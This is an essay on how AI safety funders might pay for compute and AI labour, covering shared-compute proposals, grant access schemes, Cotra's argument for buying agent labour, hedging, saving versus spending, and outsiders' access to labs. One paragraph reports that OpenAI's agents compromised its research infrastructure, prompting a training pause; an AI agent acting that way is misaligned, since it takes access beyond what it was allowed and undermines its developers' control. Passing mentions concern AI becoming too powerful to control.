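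*Just Compute*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user tylermjohn, later proposed something far more ambitious, a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and share them among academics and charities. Good researchers could do socially useful work without joining a large AI company. The nonprofit would also slow those companies down slightly by using chips they might otherwise have bought. Donors would find the idea easy to understand, and they could reserve their gifts for particular kinds of research.

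Another user asked why the same organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and judge grant applications, and why researchers would want its credits when they could have dollars. Dollars can be spent at any cloud company, or on salaries if a project needs staff more than compute. The proposal's author conceded that running a data centre probably made no sense because the overheads would be too high, but still defended giving compute, arguing that a specialised organisation could administer it efficiently and would have a clear pitch to donors.

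The concession weakens the claim about slowing the companies down. The author had wanted to buy chips to cut into the companies' supply, and worried that renting would mostly displace other cloud customers. Another commenter doubted the pitch would persuade donors, arguing that they would rather support their favourite research than a mixture. The author replied that most large donors lack the time and expertise to choose projects.

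Evidence on what researchers want is limited and old. Musser and colleagues ran CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* in June and July of that year, before ChatGPT was released. When asked what government support would be useful, most respondents chose grant funding, and many also chose compute. Heavy compute users were more likely to want additional funding spent on compute. But most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, which is evidence against the hope that free compute would keep many of them in academia. The survey covered AI researchers in general, and safety researchers who now run agents every week might well answer differently.

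Funders with money should usually give cash, as Gleave did, because researchers know better than funders what they are short of. Credits make more sense when they come from a company such as AWS or Google, which may be willing to donate compute but not the same value in cash. They also help when a team can't pay its bills in advance.

### Who gets access

Whoever runs a cluster has to keep deciding who gets to use it, because users compete for the same machines every week, whereas a funder that gives Krueger cash decides once and leaves the rest to him. Langosco foresaw that these decisions could become political, though he noted that academics already accept grants limited to particular subjects.

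Some advocates of shared resources would stop reviewing most applications and let anyone in a defined research community use the resources. They point to the time that applications take. In a 2018 workload survey, principal investigators spent 16% of their time preparing proposals. A critic objected that, without selection, nearly all of a large supply would go to projects the funder would not approve of. A cap on each user might prevent dangerous uses, but it would not stop most of the compute from going to work unrelated to safety. One advocate accepted this and suggested also restricting access by type of research.

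In a reply to Langosco, someone from EleutherAI, a research group known for its open-weight models, offered alignment researchers compute with minimal bureaucracy. That can work while the group knows most of the people who ask. The UK government's *Cloud access call* is a more open scheme that uses a lottery. Officials check that applicants are eligible, then draw 20 eligible projects by ballot and put the others on a reserve list. A ballot takes little staff time and leaves no room for favouritism, but a careless project has the same chance as an excellent one. A safety funder would still need someone to decide which projects count as safety research before the draw.

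## Should funders buy compute, or back work done close to the labs?

### Paying for AI labour

Most of the grants described so far treat compute as one of the expenses of human research. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking in 2024, thinks funders should prepare for AI to do most of the work. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid the salaries of people doing research, policy analysis and similar work. She said AIs might be better at this work than most of the grantees in a few years, and that most of the money should then go to API credits or rented GPUs.

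Her argument centres on what she calls crunch time, when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. She thinks that, by default, there might be about a year between that point and AI too powerful to control. During that year, people could use AI to make later systems safe and to build defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. This only works if the AIs stay very capable and controllable for at least about six months, and are good at more than improving AI. If they went from useful to superintelligent within weeks, there wouldn't be time to spend the money.

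The leading labs also plan to use AI for safety work. Cotra thinks they are most likely to fail by not doing enough of it. None had said what share of its AI labour would go to safety, and each would be under pressure from competitors. A lab with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very smart workers might put the equivalent of 100 on safety. An outside funder could then pay for the safety work that labs neglect.

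One episode suggests that a lab can redirect its computing to safety and security work in an emergency, but that chips freed by restricting one model mostly go back to ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks after discovering on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Up to August 6, most of the GPU use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs testing safety and security improvements. OpenAI then restricted Astra further, and the number of chips assigned to it fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost.

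Cotra wanted Open Philanthropy to keep checking how well AI could do its grantees' work, and to press grantees to test whether they could automate it. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, for example, the funder might move towards more mathematical safety research. Coefficient Giving's later grants to Resolution and Tsimerman fit that advice, though it may not have influenced them.

She also suggested accounting separately for money that buys AI for grantees. API credits usually sit inside larger grants, so a funder may not know how much it spends on them. Separate accounting would let it check each year whether AI's share of its spending was rising in line with what AI can do. Suppose inference is 5% of spending now and the funder wants it to reach 50% in six years. The share then has to grow by about 47% a year, so if it is still 5% after two years, the funder is behind schedule.

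Very large purchases would need a different approval process too. When Cotra described the process, a junior employee typically found a grant and made the case to a manager, who made the case to someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. That would be a bad way to start a billion-dollar order for AI labour. She worried most that AI would become excellent at technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking, leaving the foundation's staff with little sense of how useful it had become.

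### If the labs won't sell

Cotra had two worries about buying AI labour when it matters most. A lab well ahead of its competitors might keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker one. Or it might sell its best model at a price no foundation could pay, because the lab can't train its next model on chips that are serving customers.

Both have happened in mild form, with Anthropic's limits on Mythos 5.1 and the rise in chip rents. Cotra expected the market to be fairly open at the start of crunch time, because the leading companies were close together and their investors wanted revenue. She was much less sure what would follow, because a small lead can become a large one if AI speeds up its own improvement.

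She proposed two hedges against the price. A foundation could own GPUs, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back when it needed them. Or it could hold shares in Nvidia and other companies that gain when demand for AI rises. The effect of a hedge is easy to work out:

share of planned compute the fund can still buy = (1 − h + h × s) ÷ p

Here *h* is the fraction of the money in the hedge, *s* is the factor by which the hedge's value has changed, and *p* is the factor by which the price of compute has changed. If compute triples in price, a fund that kept everything in cash can buy a third of what it planned. If it had put half its money in shares that also tripled, it could buy two-thirds. But share prices and chip rents can move in different directions. If the shares halve while compute triples in price, the fund can buy only a quarter of what it planned, less than if it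 had kept everything in cash.

Neither hedge helps if a lab refuses to sell access to its models. Cotra pointed out that a foundation with its own chips would still have to make a deal with the lab to run the newest models on them. Without a deal, the foundation could run open-weight models, which may be enough for much safety research but not for work that needs the most capable system.

### Spending now or saving

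Holding shares for crunch time is a way of saving, and some people would save far more. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought discuss whether donors should hold most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think a donor who takes this prospect seriously should expect investments to multiply perhaps 10- to 100-fold. AI workers would also remove the hiring bottleneck that now makes organisations hard to scale, a problem Coefficient Giving says it has too.

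They acknowledge several objections to waiting. New donors may crowd out saved money, and donors' values may drift while they wait. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors. MacAskill worries, too, that learning to give away huge sums well might take years of real-world experience, however much thinking AIs can do.

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30–50%. Its main argument is that other future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding. If she waits until her $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, others might be giving a trillion that year, and her share would be about 1%.

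This is a strong argument if good opportunities are scarce and donors compete to fund them. It is weaker for compute, because $10 billion buys ten times as many tokens as $1 billion at any given price, whatever other donors do. Manifund also has an interest in donors giving now and offers its own regranting programme as a place to put $100 million.

Its point about organisations seems better to me than its arithmetic would suggest on its own.

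Groups need time to work out what to do and to build trust, and a team that has never run agents is unlikely to use $10 million of inference well in its first month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes saving for a different reason. He argues that later money will do little good, because by then people will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding (quoted under a forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*).

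Tokens for any fixed level of ability will be much cheaper next year, which is a reason not to buy in bulk today. But practice with agents has to start before then. Cotra's advice to keep testing agents on grantees' work costs little and makes sense whether funders should buy compute or back work done close to the labs.

### What is worth $50,000?

Other people doubt that charitable money should buy much compute. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one writer asked what discovery would justify spending $50,000 on compute, and whether funders should expect a clear account of how an experiment reduces the risk of catastrophe. The writer noted that an experiment costing $5,000 or $10,000 starts to compete with saving a life through GiveWell's top charities. Employers usually consider whether they need a position before they advertise it, but the writer suspected that individual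 experiments get far less scrutiny, or none.

One commenter would give very little extra money to such experiments because AI companies already run many of them. The commenter also did not expect them to work, because they could not prepare anyone for a "sharp left turn", a hypothesised point where an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.

The first objection is that a funder gains little by paying for an experiment that companies would run and publish anyway. Funders have to judge this project by project, but companies are least likely to run and publish experiments whose results could embarrass them. The second objection applies equally to experiments inside the labs, so it doesn't support funding lab-adjacent work instead. Anyone who accepts it should fund theory, though Resolution's plans show that theory can also need a lot of tokens.

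Another commenter replied that salaries cost far more than compute, and that a $10,000 compute bill would hardly make a good safety project not worth doing. This was clearly right for most of the grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's report, but it is much less clear for people who work with agents all day.

OpenAI's own researchers are the best-documented example. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. In October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. This agrees with Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days,

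$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

At that rate, $50,000 lasts about 21 working days. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough pay figures, from $50,000 a year for postdocs to over $30 million for a few stars. A nonprofit researcher who earned $150,000 and used as much AI as the median at OpenAI would cost $750,000 a year, with 80% going to inference, the reverse of the split Cotra described in 2025.

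OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, though, and its figures cover everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An outside group would pay full price, so it has more reason to be careful about spending.

Spending $600,000 a year on agents for each researcher is probably too much. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so agents add two-thirds of a person's output for each person who stays. For a researcher on $150,000, that is worth $100,000 a year. Agents would be worth $600,000 only if a researcher cost about $900,000. This is a rough guide, because the survey was hypothetical and output doesn't rise neatly with headcount. But the first tokens a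 researcher uses are probably worth more than the last, so a smaller budget could capture much of the benefit.

Agents also still need people. Given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. A funder who buys inference for a team without good ideas may mostly get more results to check.

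The argument from salaries therefore works only for small compute bills. The critic is right to ask for a reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars on agents, just as they would be if the money were for hiring several more people.

### Joining a lab or staying outside

The same question divides people who want to automate safety research. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that this work needs frontier models, a lot of compute and good tools, so an individual might be better off joining a lab's safety team first. Someone replied that plenty of people already wanted to work at the labs, and that grantmakers, governments and cloud companies could together supply several million dollars of compute for work outside the labs. The reply argued that outsiders instead lacked the software for organising agents, which could take more than two years to build. Good software might let them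 get as much from current models as others would get from the next generation.

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is a far larger bet on outside work than any discussed in that exchange. The argument about software is weaker now, because Anthropic sells a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, so outsiders can buy some of what they would have had to build. That makes working outside the labs easier, but it also means a group could spend two years on tools that a new model makes unnecessary.

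Labs also offer outsiders some help. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered researchers up to $1,000 of API credits, which the median OpenAI researcher would use in less than half a day. Anthropic has a similar programme for safety researchers. For its fellowship rounds starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic advertised four months of full-time research with a mentor, a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. That comes to roughly $65,000 in pay and $60,000 in compute. Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with open-weight models and public APIs, so their main advantage over a well-funded independent researcher was the mentor.

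Deeper access is rarer. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic was improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR could not have obtained the data with API credits. But readers have to take some of the findings on trust, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

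### Independence

This kind of access can still lead to public disagreement. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the public report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. An Anthropic employee might have found it harder to publish that conclusion.

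Funders have also worried about independence from each other. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the Long-Term Future Fund had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy since August 2023, to bring in more varied views and make funders and grantees more independent. They were concerned about one dominant funder, but the same reasoning applies to labs. A researcher who relies on one company for models, mentoring and perhaps a next job has a lot to lose by criticising it. With cash from a foundation, she can at least run her experiment on a competitor's model.

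Foundation money is not entirely separate from the labs, however. Manifund describes many future donors whose wealth is tied up in Anthropic and OpenAI. Cotra's second hedge would give a foundation a similar stake, since it would gain financially when the AI industry did. That may be worth accepting for protection against rising compute costs, but a funder that supports work on slowing AI down should know that it would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth.

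### Sparse autoencoders

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from 2023, when Anthropic and grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund both worked on sparse autoencoders. One senior researcher found only Anthropic's evidence strong enough to build on.

Access to closed models can't explain the difference, because Anthropic studied a one-layer model it had trained for the purpose and Cunningham's group studied small open-weight models. Anthropic may well have had more staff, engineering help and compute, but the fund's report gives no figures for either side's computing, so we can't tell from it whether another $50,000 of GPU time would have made the independents' evidence as convincing.

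The case shows that people on modest stipends could reach an important idea without a lab, at roughly the time a lab reached it. It also shows that the two routes are hard to separate. Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers to continue their interpretability work. If so, the fund's grants also trained staff for a lab. A funder who backed only work close to the labs would have missed these researchers at the start. Any later move to Anthropic would count as a loss to a funder who valued only outside work.
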